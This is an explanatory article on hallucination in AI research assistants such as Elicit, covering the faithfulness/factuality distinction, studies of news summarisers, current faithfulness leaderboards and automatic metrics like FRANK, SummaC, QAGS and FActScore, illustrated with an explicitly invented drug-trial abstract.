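# Hallucination in AI research assistants and the remedies tested against it

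## What can go wrong when a language model reads papers for a researcher

An AI research assistant is a program that searches the scientific literature for papers relevant to a question, summarises them with a language model and gives the researcher an answer with references. The non-profit laboratory Ought built an early one, Elicit, on OpenAI's GPT-3. In an essay for the OECD, Byun and Stuhlmüller, two of Ought's founders, called it the only research assistant at the time to use a large pretrained language model. Ought's *Elicit*, a progress report from spring 2022, reported about 1,500 users a month.

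The best-known fault of language models that read papers is hallucination, which means presenting content as fact when the papers do not support it or, if there is no paper to go by, when the facts do not. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) traces the word to computer vision, where it had the more positive sense of filling in missing detail in an image. Researchers who work on text adopted it for output that reads fluently but has no basis in its source. The fluency makes such output hard to catch. Proposed remedies include answers that contain quotations, models that criticise their own output, and checks that alter the source to see how the answer changes.

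### Text, one token at a time

A language model is a text predictor. It takes a run of tokens (words or fragments of words) and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. After "The dog chased the", in Byun and Stuhlmüller's example, GPT-3 gives "cat" 12%, "man" 6%, "car" 5% and "ball" 4%. The program picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. The probability of a whole answer is the product of these single predictions:

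P(x₁, …, xₙ | prompt) = P(x₁ | prompt) × P(x₂ | prompt, x₁) × … × P(xₙ | prompt, x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

A language model's probabilities are set in training, when it receives a stretch of text, mostly from the web, and predicts what follows. When it predicts badly, the training algorithm adjusts its parameters to make the real continuation more likely next time. This procedure favors true sentences only to the extent that they are also common. *Hallucination to Truth* (2025), a review of research on fact-checking, likewise says that training rewards coherent and fitting text, and that the model has no explicit mechanism for telling true statements from false ones.

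A paper that the assistant passes to the model is, as far as the formula goes, just a longer prompt. Suppose the prompt contains this abstract, invented along with the drug in it:

> We randomised 240 adults with type 2 diabetes to tavorine or placebo for 12 weeks. In our earlier pilot study, systolic blood pressure fell by 11 mmHg. In the present trial it fell by 4 mmHg more with tavorine than with placebo.

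Suppose a model has written "In this trial tavorine lowered systolic pressure by". The next token should be 4, but 11 also appears in the abstract beside nearly the same words, and 10 is a round figure that often follows such phrases in other abstracts. All three get some probability. If the model produces 11, every later prediction depends on text that contains 11, and the next sentence may well call the effect large. *Mitigating Hallucination in Abstractive Summarization with Domain-Conditional Mutual Information* (2024) describes this as a snowball effect, in which explanations conform to an initial mistake.

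### Faithfulness, factuality and the terms around them

An output is faithful if the source supports everything in it, where the source is the text that the model receives or retrieves and is supposed to report. It is factual if it is true, whatever the source contains. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) drew this distinction for abstractive summarisation, which means writing summaries in new words instead of copying sentences from the document. The paper also split unfaithful content into two kinds. Ji and colleagues define intrinsic hallucination as content that contradicts the source, such as a summary that dates the approval of the first Ebola vaccine to 2021 when the article gives 2019. They define extrinsic hallucination as content that the source neither supports nor contradicts, such as a remark on Chinese clinical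 trials when the article never mentions China.

The two papers define intrinsic and extrinsic hallucinations slightly differently. Maynez and colleagues count any false combination of material from the document as intrinsic. Their example is a summary that calls Sadiq Khan a former mayor of London, when the article mentions Khan and the mayoralty but does not confirm that he had held it. The article does not rule this out either, so the error would be extrinsic under Ji and colleagues' wording. Extrinsic content can also be true. One model correctly added the year 2016 to its summary of the same article, which gave no year.

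One way to test for hallucination is to check whether the source text entails each claim, meaning each single statement that someone can check by itself. A text entails a claim if the claim must be true when the text is. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a textbook, sorts pairs of texts into three classes: entailment, contradiction and neutral. These closely match the types of hallucination, since a contradicted claim is an intrinsic hallucination and a neutral claim is an extrinsic one. In practice, requiring that the claim must be true is too strict. The guidelines in *A Survey on Recognizing Textual Entailment as an NLP Evaluation* (2020) ask only whether a typical reader would infer that the claim is most likely true, and they let the reader use common knowledge, such as the fact that a company has a chief executive. It is unclear how much a cardiologist may treat as common knowledge.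 Entailment also runs in only one direction. "Tavorine lowered blood pressure in adults with type 2 diabetes" does not entail that it lowers blood pressure in adults generally, and summaries are prone to broadening claims in this way.

Usage has become less settled since. In *HalluLens*, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) measure extrinsic hallucination against the model's training data and treat factuality as a separate problem. If a model's training data ends in September 2023 and it names Tokyo as the latest Summer Olympics, they consider it out of date but not hallucinating. They do count it as hallucination when a model is given a document that places the 2024 Games on Mars and answers "Paris", even though Paris is correct. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) adopts their scheme, *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) keeps the older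 one, and *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) takes the overlap between such schemes as a sign that the field is still working out its categories. Two papers that report rates of extrinsic hallucination can therefore have counted different things. The older usage is more practical for research assistants, because a reader can usually open the cited paper but can hardly ever inspect the training data, and even Bang and colleagues have to assume that it includes Wikipedia.

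*How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters* (2020) introduced the name "closed-book question answering" for when a model answers without documents, using only what it learned in training. Retrieval, which means finding documents and putting them in the model's prompt, can make answers much more accurate, but it doesn't stop the model from making things up. *NanoKnow* (2026) tested a family of small models on questions whose answers appear in their own training data. Every model became much more accurate when its prompt included a passage with the answer, though the larger models gained less. But Ought found that GPT-3 sometimes made things up even with the entire abstract in its prompt, when it could have copied the most relevant sentence word for word. Results like *NanoKnow*'s therefore don't show that retrieval has more or less solved the problem, though many people conclude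 that it has. The UBC Wiki, for example, calls such systems "unlikely to hallucinate" in a guide to AI search tools.

A model abstains when it declines to answer or says that it does not know. The boundary of abstention is unclear. *Know Your Limits* (2024) recognises partial abstention, where a model says it does not know but guesses anyway, and the scoring instructions of *AbstentionBench* (2025) also count a response as abstention if it points out what is wrong with the question.

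### One question, step by step

Suppose a researcher asks an AI assistant whether the drug tavorine lowers blood pressure in people with type 2 diabetes. The assistant first searches for papers. As of 25 April 2022, for example, Elicit removed words such as "the" and "a" from the question and fetched the titles and abstracts of the top 1,000 matches from Semantic Scholar, a database of papers (Ought, 2022). If a large trial that found no effect refers to the drug only by its laboratory code, the keyword search will miss it. The assistant's answer will then be too favourable to the drug, even if it is faithful to the papers it found.

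Language models then ranked the 1,000 candidates by relevance, using only titles and abstracts, and selected eight. A study in rats or a badly run trial can rank first because its title repeats the question. Ought conceded that Elicit summarised the findings of bad studies in the same way as those of good ones. Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, warned readers not to assume that the four papers behind an Elicit answer were the best available.

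In the reading step, a version of GPT-3 with extra training on about 2,000 examples reduced each abstract to a one-sentence takeaway. Its takeaway from the tavorine abstract might be that blood pressure fell "after a year of treatment". The trial lasted 12 weeks, so this is an intrinsic hallucination, and anyone who compares the takeaway with the abstract will see it. But if a third of the participants dropped out and only the body of the paper reports it, a faithful summary of the abstract will leave that out, and comparing the two won't reveal the omission.

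When an assistant extracts data from papers into a table, it can enter a number that appears in the source but refers to something else. Under "size of effect", for example, it might enter 11 mmHg, a figure from the abstract's sentence about a pilot study that is nearly three times the result of the trial itself. A check that only looks for the number in the source will pass it. Ought warned of this kind of error, saying that Elicit could misunderstand what a number refers to. The assistant can also enter a number that the source does not give. If an abstract omits the number of participants, the assistant should say so. Elicit's prompt for this column told the model to try to answer, but to reply that the paper did not mention the matter if it really did not know. This wording favours answering, and a model trained on many abstracts of similar trials may enter a plausible number such as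 200.

In synthesis, the model combines the rows of takeaways. Suppose two of the trials found that tavorine reduced blood pressure slightly and a third found no reduction. If the model then writes "Trials consistently show that tavorine lowers blood pressure," its claim doesn't follow from the three takeaways, alone or together, even though each is accurate.

The last step is citation. The answer opens with the statement that high blood pressure raises the risk of stroke, and cites the 12-week trial. The statement is true, but the paper on the trial contains nothing about stroke. Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, proposed a standard for such cases, Attributable to Identified Sources, under which human judges decide whether the named source supports the statement. This citation fails that standard. Maynez and colleagues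 would accept a true addition to a summary if it improves the summary, which seems reasonable for a news digest. That rule works badly for research, because a reference is a claim about what a paper contains, and here that claim is false. In the worst case, the cited paper does not exist.

### The exchange about Elicit

In April 2022, Domenic Rosati commented on Ought's progress report to ask what the company did technically about unfaithful output from Elicit, beyond giving users control over its suggestions through the interface. He cited FRANK, a 2021 study of factual errors in summaries, and wrote that the consequences could be very dangerous if a biomedical user received a figure that the model had taken from a neighbouring sentence or had produced because it was the most likely token.

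GopherCite, a model that backs its answers with verified quotes, had appeared that year, and Rosati read its results as showing that this self-support does not fully ensure factuality. He believed that models that explain themselves have the same weakness, since they can hallucinate the explanation too. He tentatively suggested that models for science should "self-criticize" their outputs, for example by providing counterfactual outputs that someone could check.

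The answer came on 20 April 2022. The Alignment Forum's page *All of stuhlmueller's Comments + Replies* lists it among the comments of Andreas Stuhlmüller, Ought's co-founder. Faithfulness was still an open problem, he wrote. Ought had relied mostly on imitative fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of good output, and had brought misrepresentations down to about 10%, a level he called "obviously still unacceptable". He expected that reasonable performance would take some combination of eight techniques:

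1. Fine-tuning together with reinforcement learning from human preferences, in which people compare outputs and training favours the ones they prefer.
2. Adversarial data generation, the deliberate construction of cases that provoke errors, as material for the same kinds of training.
3. Verifier models that check outputs, on the assumption that evaluating an answer is easier than generating one.
4. Decomposition of verification, which means generating particular ways in which a claim could be wrong and testing them (Elicit later ran an experiment along these lines).
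5. Debate, which he glossed as "self-criticism".
6. Feedback from users who highlight where the model is wrong.
7. Tracking the supporting information for each statement and through each chain of reasoning.
8. Voting among models with different training datasets.

Stuhlmüller's 10% figure is hard to interpret because he did not say what counted as a misrepresentation, how many outputs Ought had examined or who had judged them. Five days later Ought told its users to think of Elicit's content as "around 80-90% accurate", which is compatible with his figure but also comes from Ought and covers more than summaries. Even if the 10% figure is right, it is a high rate for a tool that shows eight papers at a time. If each takeaway had a 10% chance of misrepresenting its abstract, independently of the others, a table of eight would contain at least one misrepresentation 57% of the time (1 − 0.9⁸).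 Ought reported that its first round of fine-tuning made the takeaways more relevant but worsened hallucination, which fell only after repeated rounds on better data.

Stuhlmüller's list names self-criticism, and its tracking of supporting information is similar to quotation. It has no entry for counterfactual outputs, although testing the ways a claim could be wrong comes close. Rosati's doubts therefore remained, and they amount to three questions that experiments can answer. The first is whether quote support, which attaches a word-for-word passage to an answer as evidence, reduces errors, since the assistant could accurately quote the pilot-study sentence beneath its figure of 11 mmHg. The second is whether self-critique, in which a model looks for errors in its own output and usually revises it, reduces errors when that same model misread the abstract. The third is whether errors are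 reduced by counterfactual checks, in which someone changes the source or the claim and observes whether the output changes as it should. For example, someone could replace the 4 in the tavorine abstract with a 9 and ask again. If the assistant still answers 11, its figure did not come from the result of the trial.

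## Why summarisers add what the source does not say

An assistant that reports 200 participants when the abstract gives no number has added something to its source. Maynez and colleagues measured how often systems summarising news articles did this, and how often they misstated what the source did contain. Those systems are long out of date, but the experiment is still useful for finding causes, because the systems all learned to summarise from one public dataset and the researchers checked that dataset's own summaries for the same faults.

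### Five hundred BBC articles

The dataset, XSum (short for "extreme summarization"), pairs 226,711 BBC articles with one-sentence summaries. Each summary is the introductory sentence a journalist wrote to go above the article. A system receives the article without that sentence and has to produce it. Copying a sentence from the article rarely works, so the system has to write a new one.

Maynez and colleagues had people evaluate four systems. PTGEN is a recurrent network, an older design that processes text one word at a time, and it can copy words directly from the article. TCONVS2S is a convolutional network that also receives information about the article's topics. TRANS2S is a transformer, the design behind today's language models, and was trained only on XSum. BERTS2S is a transformer of the same size that started from the weights of BERT, a model Google had trained on a large body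 of text. The researchers dropped a fifth system, built on an early GPT model, because it scored badly on automatic measures.

The researchers drew 500 articles at random and collected five summaries of each, one from every system and the BBC's own. Three trained annotators compared each of the 2,500 summaries with its article. They were told to ignore the quality of the writing, mark every span of words that the article did not support, and label it intrinsic or extrinsic. A summary counted as hallucinated only if all three annotators gave the same label to at least one word, which makes the rates conservative. Annotators then judged whether each system summary with marked words was true, with the help of Wikipedia and Google.

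| Summaries by | Intrinsic | Extrinsic | Either | Extrinsic but true | True share of extrinsic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PTGEN | 19.9% | 63.3% | 75.3% | 2.2% | 3% |
| TCONVS2S | 17.7% | 71.5% | 78.5% | 5.0% | 7% |
| TRANS2S | 19.1% | 68.1% | 79.3% | 3.4% | 5% |
| BERTS2S | 16.9% | 64.1% | 73.1% | 6.6% | 10% |
| BBC journalists | 7.4% | 73.1% | 76.9% | not judged | not judged |

Every column but the last gives percentages of the 500 summaries, and the last is calculated from the others. Maynez and colleagues write that over 90% of BERTS2S's hallucinations were wrong, but this treats the 6.6% as a share of the hallucinations, when their table gives it as a share of all summaries. The corrected figure is just under 90%, so the error makes little difference. More importantly, the table understates how many individual additions were true, because the annotators judged each sentence as a whole.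 A sentence with one correct addition and one invented name was marked false. The GPT-based system's summary with the correct year 2016, for instance, also turned the politician Zac Goldsmith into "Zac Goldwin".

The oddest row is the last one. Professional journalists added unsupported material more often than any of the machines did.

### How a summariser learns to add a first name

The opening sentence of a news story usually introduces people by full name and office, and the body can then call them "Mr" and a surname. XSum removes the opening sentence from the article and uses it as the target summary, so much of what the target contains is missing from the text the system receives.

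*Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* (Cao, Dong and Cheung, 2021) gives an example from BART, a later and stronger model that was also trained on XSum. One sentence in the article reads "Mr Juncker told the European Parliament it was 'not a time to take fright'". BART's summary begins "European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker has set out his proposals". The office and first name are correct, but neither appears in the article.

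The training objective explains why a model picks this up. For an article D and a journalist's summary made of the tokens y₁, y₂, …, yₙ, training adjusts the model to make this quantity small:

loss = −[log P(y₁ | D) + log P(y₂ | D, y₁) + … + log P(yₙ | D, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)]

If the journalist wrote "Jean-Claude" in the summary and the article has only "Mr Juncker", a model that gives "Jean-Claude" a probability of 0.01 adds 4.6 to the loss for that token (using natural logarithms). At a probability of 0.6, it adds only 0.5. The model can reduce this loss only by giving more probability to a name that the article lacks. Probability given to the faithful "Mr" raises the loss exactly as much as probability given to an invented "Pierre". After some 200,000 articles, the model has learned to turn a surname in the article into a full name with a title in the summary, and it will do this even for people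 whose first names it has never encountered.

The kind of learned association that correctly supplied "Jean-Claude" can also override what an article does say. The article about Zac Goldsmith gives his first name and mentions that he hoped to win over supporters of the party UKIP, but PTGEN's summary called him "UKIP leader Nigel Goldsmith". UKIP's best-known leader was Nigel Farage, so "Nigel" was probably the most likely next word after "UKIP leader".

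Cao and colleagues found that a good deal of such knowledge came from XSum itself rather than from pretraining, the earlier and much larger round of training on general text. They trained two models to fill in a name missing from a summary, one on XSum and the other on a collection of CNN and Daily Mail stories. Many of the true additions were likely under the XSum model but very unlikely under the other. The researchers then looked up the ten training articles in each collection that were most similar to each source. Names whose probability differed widely between the two models appeared 2.19 times on average in the ten XSum articles, and 0.77 times in the ten from CNN and the Daily Mail.

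Pretraining seems to help. BERTS2S differs from TRANS2S mainly in starting from BERT's weights. Fewer of its summaries contained hallucinations, and a larger share of its additions were true (10% against 5%).

Cao and colleagues tested fairly directly how much the journalists' summaries contribute to the problem. They retrained BART with a penalty on names and numbers in those summaries that a classifier judged to be neither in the article nor recognisably true. With the strongest penalty, 32.8% of the names and numbers in BART's output were missing from the article, compared with 43.2% under the same training method without the penalty. The share that the classifier rated as true rose from 82.8% to 92.5%. This second result is somewhat suspect because the same classifier set the penalty and scored the output, but two independent automatic measures of faithfulness also improved. The penalty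 also made BART's summaries somewhat less like the journalists'. The journalists' summaries therefore account for part of the problem, but about a third of the names and numbers still came from outside the article.

Noisy references explain much less about intrinsic errors. Only 7.4% of the BBC summaries contained one, and some of those are hardly errors. For example, a journalist may write "President Obama" above an article that mentions Obama and the presidency without connecting them. Systems trained on these summaries produced more than twice as many intrinsic hallucinations, which Maynez and colleagues attribute to poor inference across the document. A system can take every word from the article and still combine the words into a false statement. PTGEN's copying mechanism gave it the fewest extrinsic hallucinations but the most intrinsic ones.

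### May a scientific summary contain true additions?

Cao and colleagues also counted additions one at a time, which Maynez and colleagues had not done. They had five people label 2,838 names, places, dates and numbers in 800 of BART's summaries. The source articles supported 67.7% of these items. Another 15.5% were unsupported but true, 14.8% were unsupported and either false or impossible to confirm, and the remaining 1.9% misused something from the article. About 51% of the unsupported items were therefore true, compared with 10% for the best system in the earlier study. BART was a better model, but much of the difference must come from judging single items instead of whole sentences. *Large Language Models Hallucination* states that extrinsic hallucinations are often accurate, but how often depends on whether items or sentences are judged.

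Maynez and colleagues accept such additions because people draw on what they know when they summarise, and a sports report is better when its writer understands the game. Cao and colleagues add that readers sometimes need the extra knowledge to understand the summary, for example if they don't know who Mr Juncker is. The same argument applies fairly well to science. An abstract written for diabetologists may report a change in HbA1c without explaining the term. A summary for patients is better if it explains that HbA1c is "a measure of average blood sugar over the past two to three months", but a rule against all unsupported content would forbid that explanation.

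A reader cannot tell from a summary alone whether an addition is true or false. Suppose that a summary of the tavorine abstract says the patients took 10 mg a day, but the abstract gives no dose. If most tavorine trials used 10 mg, this one may have too, and the addition would be true, like "Jean-Claude". If this trial tested 20 mg, the addition is false, like "Nigel". Even the classifier that Cao and colleagues built to separate true additions from false ones did poorly. Only 61% of the items it labelled as true additions were true additions.

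Additions to news summaries are also easier to check than additions to scientific ones. Anyone can look up the first name of a president of the European Commission, but the dose in a new trial may be recorded in only one paper. A model's background knowledge comes from earlier work, so when a trial contradicts earlier ones, the most likely completion is the old result. This is also when a researcher most needs an accurate summary. Even true additions can do damage. If the summary of one trial includes a finding that the model learned from another, a reviewer who collects such summaries will count that finding twice.

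The objections apply most strongly to additions about what a study did or found, and only weakly to explanations of terms such as HbA1c. A sensible rule would let research assistants explain a paper's terms, provided they mark the explanations as such, but not add anything to its methods or results.

### Current models with the document in front of them

The main public tests now forbid all outside knowledge. Vectara, a company that sells software for detecting and correcting hallucinations, runs the *Hallucination Leaderboard*, which measures how often models hallucinate when they summarise articles. Its first set of 1,000 articles had become too easy, with the lowest rates at 0.6% to 0.8% in August 2025. Late that year the company replaced it with more than 7,700 articles from fields including medicine, law and science, some as long as 32,000 tokens. The prompt restricts the model to the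 passage and includes the instruction "Do not infer".

The lowest rate on the new articles was 3.3%, for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap model. The rate for Gemini 3 Pro, then Google's newest and strongest model, was 13.6%. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1 were all above 10%. Rates rose with the length and difficulty of the article, so they are probably high for scientific papers too. Rates have not obviously fallen since. CodingFleet's *AI Model Hallucination Rates 2026* (2026), a blog post that copies Vectara's table of May 2026, lists Claude Haiku 4.5 at 9.8%, Gemini 3.1 Pro at 10.4% and Claude Opus 4.7 at 12.0%.

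One possible reason stronger models do worse is that models trained to reason at length draw inferences, which this prompt prohibits but a reader might accept. Another is that Vectara's own detector, which does all the scoring, marks such inferences as hallucinations even when they are sound. The published rates are not enough to determine which explanation is correct.

Google DeepMind's FACTS Grounding sets a broader task, with 1,719 requests that each come with a document of up to 32,000 tokens and ask for a long answer drawn only from that document. Gemini 2.0 Flash had the best score in the first results, 83.6%, according to *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025). Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, kept the requests but changed the model judges that score the answers, and the best score became 74.2%, for Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5 scored 69.6%, Gemini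 3 Pro 69.0% and Claude 4.5 Opus 62.1%. Not every failed answer contains a hallucination, because an answer also fails if it dodges the request. However, a single unsupported claim is enough to fail a long answer that is otherwise faithful. The judges also agree only moderately with human raters.

A newer or more knowledgeable model is not necessarily more faithful to its source. Gemini 3 Pro came first in the FACTS suite overall, which also tests search, images and closed-book answering, but it did worse than its predecessor at keeping to a document. Vectara's results point the same way.

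The *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) reports hallucination rates from 6.26% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 20.74% for Qwen2.5-72B, with GPT-4.1 at 11.94%. These rates may be too low. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025), which introduced the judge used to produce them, reports that it tends to miss hallucinations. The judge also usually passes summaries that people had labelled "benign", meaning that the unsupported content is something a reader would probably accept, so the dispute over whether true additions count as hallucinations affects these rates too.

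None of this is comparable with the 73% to 79% that Maynez and colleagues found, because the articles, summary lengths and counting methods all differ. The causes have also changed. The systems of 2020 had learned to reproduce the opening sentences of news stories, which pushed them to supply missing first names. A current assistant works from a prompt that tells it to keep to the passage, so that pressure is presumably much weaker. Current models also have far more background knowledge, yet HKU Business School's *A New In-Depth Report of AI Large Language Models* found that 37 models were, on the whole, better at keeping to what they had been given than at getting facts right.

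Neither Vectara nor Cheng and colleagues break their failures down by type. Other work suggests that many of the remaining errors are small and occur in summaries that are mostly right. *Averaging Bias* (2026) examined summaries that people had labelled faithful but in which five model judges all flagged the same sentence. An annotator rechecked 78 such sentences from four benchmarks and found 61 of them unfaithful. Researchers now also classify errors much subtler than wrong names and dates. The categories in *Mycelium* (2026) include opinions stated as fact, changes of tense or modality (such as "may" becoming "does"), and "nuanced meaning shift". For *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (2025), a researcher checked chatbots' answers about a set of documents sentence by sentence, using an existing scheme with categories such as misstated numbers and wrong dates. Some of the hallucinations fitted only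 under "miscellaneous", so the researcher had to devise new categories for them.

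## How faithfulness is measured

Maynez and colleagues had people mark unsupported words, Vectara uses its own detector, and Cheng and colleagues use language models as judges. The rates they report are only as reliable as those methods. *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK* (Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov, 2021), which Rosati cited in his comment to Ought, was an early attempt to test the automatic methods. Pagnoni and colleagues sorted the errors in machine-written summaries into types, had people label 2,250 summaries, and compared automatic scores with the labels. They use the term "factuality", but they measured faithfulness, because they treated the source article as the truth.

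### Seven types of error

FRANK illustrates its error types with examples about an Ebola vaccine. The examples below apply the same types to the tavorine abstract (a fall of 4 mmHg more than placebo over 12 weeks, after a fall of 11 mmHg in the pilot study).

| Type | What is wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Relation | The verb does not match the source | Tavorine raised systolic pressure by 4 mmHg compared with placebo. |
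| Entity | The main participants are wrong or swapped | Pressure fell by 4 mmHg more with placebo than with tavorine. |
| Circumstance | The time, place or manner is wrong | Pressure fell by 4 mmHg more with tavorine over 12 months. |
| Coreference | A pronoun refers to the wrong thing or to nothing | Tavorine lowered pressure by 4 mmHg. They had expected more. |
| Discourse link | Two statements stand in the wrong order or causal relation | After finding a fall of 4 mmHg, the researchers ran a pilot study. |
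| Out of article | The source does not contain the information | Patients took 10 mg of tavorine a day. |
| Grammatical | The sentence is too garbled to mean anything | Tavorine the placebo have fallen 240. |

The out-of-article type is extrinsic hallucination under another name. Most of the others are ways of being intrinsically wrong.

The summaries covered 250 articles from XSum and 250 from the CNN and Daily Mail collection. Three workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, judged whether the article supported each of the 4,942 sentences and, if not, which types of error the sentence contained. Their agreement on whether a sentence was supported was moderate, with a kappa of 0.58 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect). Where all three found a sentence unfaithful, their kappa for the type of error was only 0.39. The majority verdict matched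 an expert's much more closely, with a kappa of 0.86 on a sample of 201 items.

The low agreement on types is understandable. If a summary says that pressure fell by 11 mmHg in the main trial, one annotator might call the amount wrong and another might say that the summary attached the right amount to the wrong study.

Errors appeared in 92% of the XSum summaries and 43% of the CNN and Daily Mail summaries. One model, the pointer-generator network, made errors in over 96% of its XSum summaries but only 26% of its CNN and Daily Mail summaries, where it could copy whole sentences. A model's error rate therefore means little unless the reader knows which texts it summarised.

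### How well the automatic scores agreed with people

Pagnoni and colleagues measured how well the metrics agreed with human ratings using partial correlations, which remove the effect of differences between datasets and between summarisers. A correlation is 1 when a score rises exactly in line with human ratings and 0 when the two have no linear relation. A simple correlation would have made the metrics look better than they were, because XSum summaries contain far more errors. A metric that gave all of them low scores would correlate with human ratings even if its scores did not separate good XSum summaries from bad ones.

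| Metric | What it compares | All | CNN/Daily Mail | XSum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | Word sequences shared with a human-written summary | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.16 |
| BERTScore (precision) | Words of similar meaning in summary and article | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| FactCC | Whether the article entails each sentence | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.07 |
| DAE | Whether the article entails each grammatical link between words | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.04 |
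| QAGS | Answers from the summary and from the article | 0.06 | 0.13 | −0.02 |
| FEQA | Answers from the summary and from the article | 0.00 | −0.01 | 0.02 |

These results are poor, since even the best overall correlation, 0.27, accounts for only about 7% of the variation in human ratings left after the adjustment. The two entailment metrics did reasonably well on CNN and Daily Mail summaries but almost failed on XSum, where summaries often add information from outside the article. FactCC's developers trained it on artificial errors, such as swapped pronouns, that they had put into correct sentences, and newer summarisers made fewer errors of that kind.

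ROUGE, the standard score for summaries, counts the words and word sequences that a summary shares with a human-written reference. Wang, Cho and Lewis (2020), in *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries*, point out that adding "not" to a sentence reverses its meaning but leaves nearly all its words in place. The same can happen to a trial result. Take this reference:

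> Tavorine lowered systolic blood pressure more than placebo in adults with diabetes.

Changing "lowered" to "raised" reverses the finding, but 11 of the 12 words and 9 of the 11 pairs of neighbouring words still match, so the false summary gets ROUGE scores of 0.92 on single words and 0.82 on pairs. A correct summary with different wording, "Patients with diabetes who took tavorine had a larger fall in systolic pressure than those on placebo," scores only 0.55 on single words and 0.07 on pairs. FRANK found the same weakness in its data. ROUGE-L detected some content from outside the article, but it correlated negatively with relation, entity and circumstance errors.

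### Entailment, sentence by sentence

An entailment classifier takes two texts and gives the probability that the first entails the second. Early attempts to score summaries by whether the source article entailed them did little better than guessing. In *SummaC*, Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021) attributed this to a mismatch in length, because the classifiers had learned from pairs of single sentences but researchers were giving them whole articles. In one example, a classifier gave a probability of 0.91 that an article entailed a three-sentence summary, though the last sentence had no support in the article.

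SummaC splits both texts into sentences and runs the classifier on every pair. For each summary sentence it keeps the highest probability that any source sentence gives it, and then it averages these values. With N summary sentences, and Eᵢⱼ as the probability that source sentence i entails summary sentence j:

score = (1/N) × Σⱼ maxᵢ Eᵢⱼ

In the example with the unsupported last sentence, the three maxima are 0.98, 0.99 and 0.04, which average 0.67.

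Now suppose an assistant summarises the tavorine abstract as follows, with the pilot study's figure in place of the trial's:

> In a 12-week trial, 240 adults with type 2 diabetes took tavorine or placebo. Tavorine lowered systolic blood pressure by 11 mmHg more than placebo.

A classifier might give these probabilities (the numbers are invented):

| Source sentence | Entails first summary sentence | Entails second summary sentence |
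|---|---|---|
| We randomised 240 adults… | 0.97 | 0.02 |
| In our earlier pilot study… fell by 11 mmHg | 0.01 | 0.35 |
| In the present trial it fell by 4 mmHg more… | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| **Highest** | **0.97** | **0.35** |

The score is (0.97 + 0.35) / 2 = 0.66. Whether the summary passes depends on the threshold, which Laban and colleagues set separately for each dataset. The pilot-study sentence also raises the score, although the wrong number came from it. A correct summary could also score badly. The source sentence with the true result refers to blood pressure only as "it", so a classifier given that sentence alone cannot identify what fell. Larger blocks of text should help, but when Laban and colleagues tried two sentences at a time, accuracy hardly changed (74.7% against 74.4%).

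Those percentages are balanced accuracy, the average of the share of faithful summaries that the method passes and the share of unfaithful ones that it flags. Guessing scores 50%. Across six datasets, a version of SummaC that uses all the probabilities instead of only the highest scored 74.4%. The best question-based method scored 69.4%, and a classifier that processed whole documents scored 61.3%. On the summaries that Maynez and colleagues had annotated, SummaC scored only 66.4%.

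Splitting the source article into sentences mattered less when the classifier had better training data. It raised the score of the simple version of SummaC from 57.4% to 70.3% with a classifier trained on one standard dataset, but lowered the score from 73.1% to 72.1% with a classifier also trained on a second dataset.

Sentence-level entailment is still in use. *Faithful by Design* (2026) applied it to 1,800 clinical trial summaries written by GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and defined faithfulness as the share of sentences with an entailment probability above 0.5. It gave a small classifier the whole trial record at once, the arrangement that worked badly for some of Laban and colleagues' models.

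### Asking questions of both texts

Wang and colleagues' method, QAGS, generates questions whose answers are names and noun phrases in a summary. A second model answers each question twice, once from the summary and once from the source. QAGS then scores each pair of answers by word overlap and averages the scores over about 20 questions.

One question about the tavorine summary would be how much more tavorine lowered blood pressure than placebo did. The summary gives "11 mmHg" and the source "4 mmHg". The wrong answer gets half marks because one of its two words, the unit, matches. A correct answer can also be marked wrong. Scialom, Dray and colleagues (2021) point out in *QuestEval* that "ACL" and "Association for Computational Linguistics" score zero because they share no words, though they name the same organisation.

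QuestEval also generates questions from the source and checks whether the summary answers them. This catches omissions, such as missing side effects. A learned weight gives more importance to questions that human summaries usually answer. The combined score is the harmonic mean of the two parts, which stays low if either part is low. On one set of news summaries, it correlated at 0.42 with human ratings of faithfulness, compared with 0.20 for the researchers' version of QAGS. The other part alone, without the omission questions, correlated at 0.47. That makes sense, because leaving something out is a different fault from making something up, and a single score for both is hard to interpret.

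QAGS is an example of why a metric's first results should be treated with caution. Wang and colleagues reported a correlation of 0.55 on CNN and Daily Mail summaries, using 235 outputs from one system. FRANK reported 0.13 on the same collection with five systems. The adjustment for differences between systems cannot explain the gap, because Wang and colleagues used only one system.

### Counting supported claims

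A sentence can be partly right. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, found that 40% of the sentences in ChatGPT's biographies mixed supported and unsupported information. Their method therefore splits a text into atomic facts, short statements with one piece of information each, and checks each against a chosen source. If A is the list of claims in a text:

score = (number of claims in A that the source supports) / (number of claims in A)

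A model's FActScore is the average over its responses, leaving out those where it abstained.

The tavorine summary contains seven claims:

1. The trial lasted 12 weeks.
2. It had 240 participants.
3. They were adults.
4. They had type 2 diabetes.
5. They took tavorine or placebo.
6. Tavorine lowered systolic pressure more than placebo did.
7. The difference was 11 mmHg.

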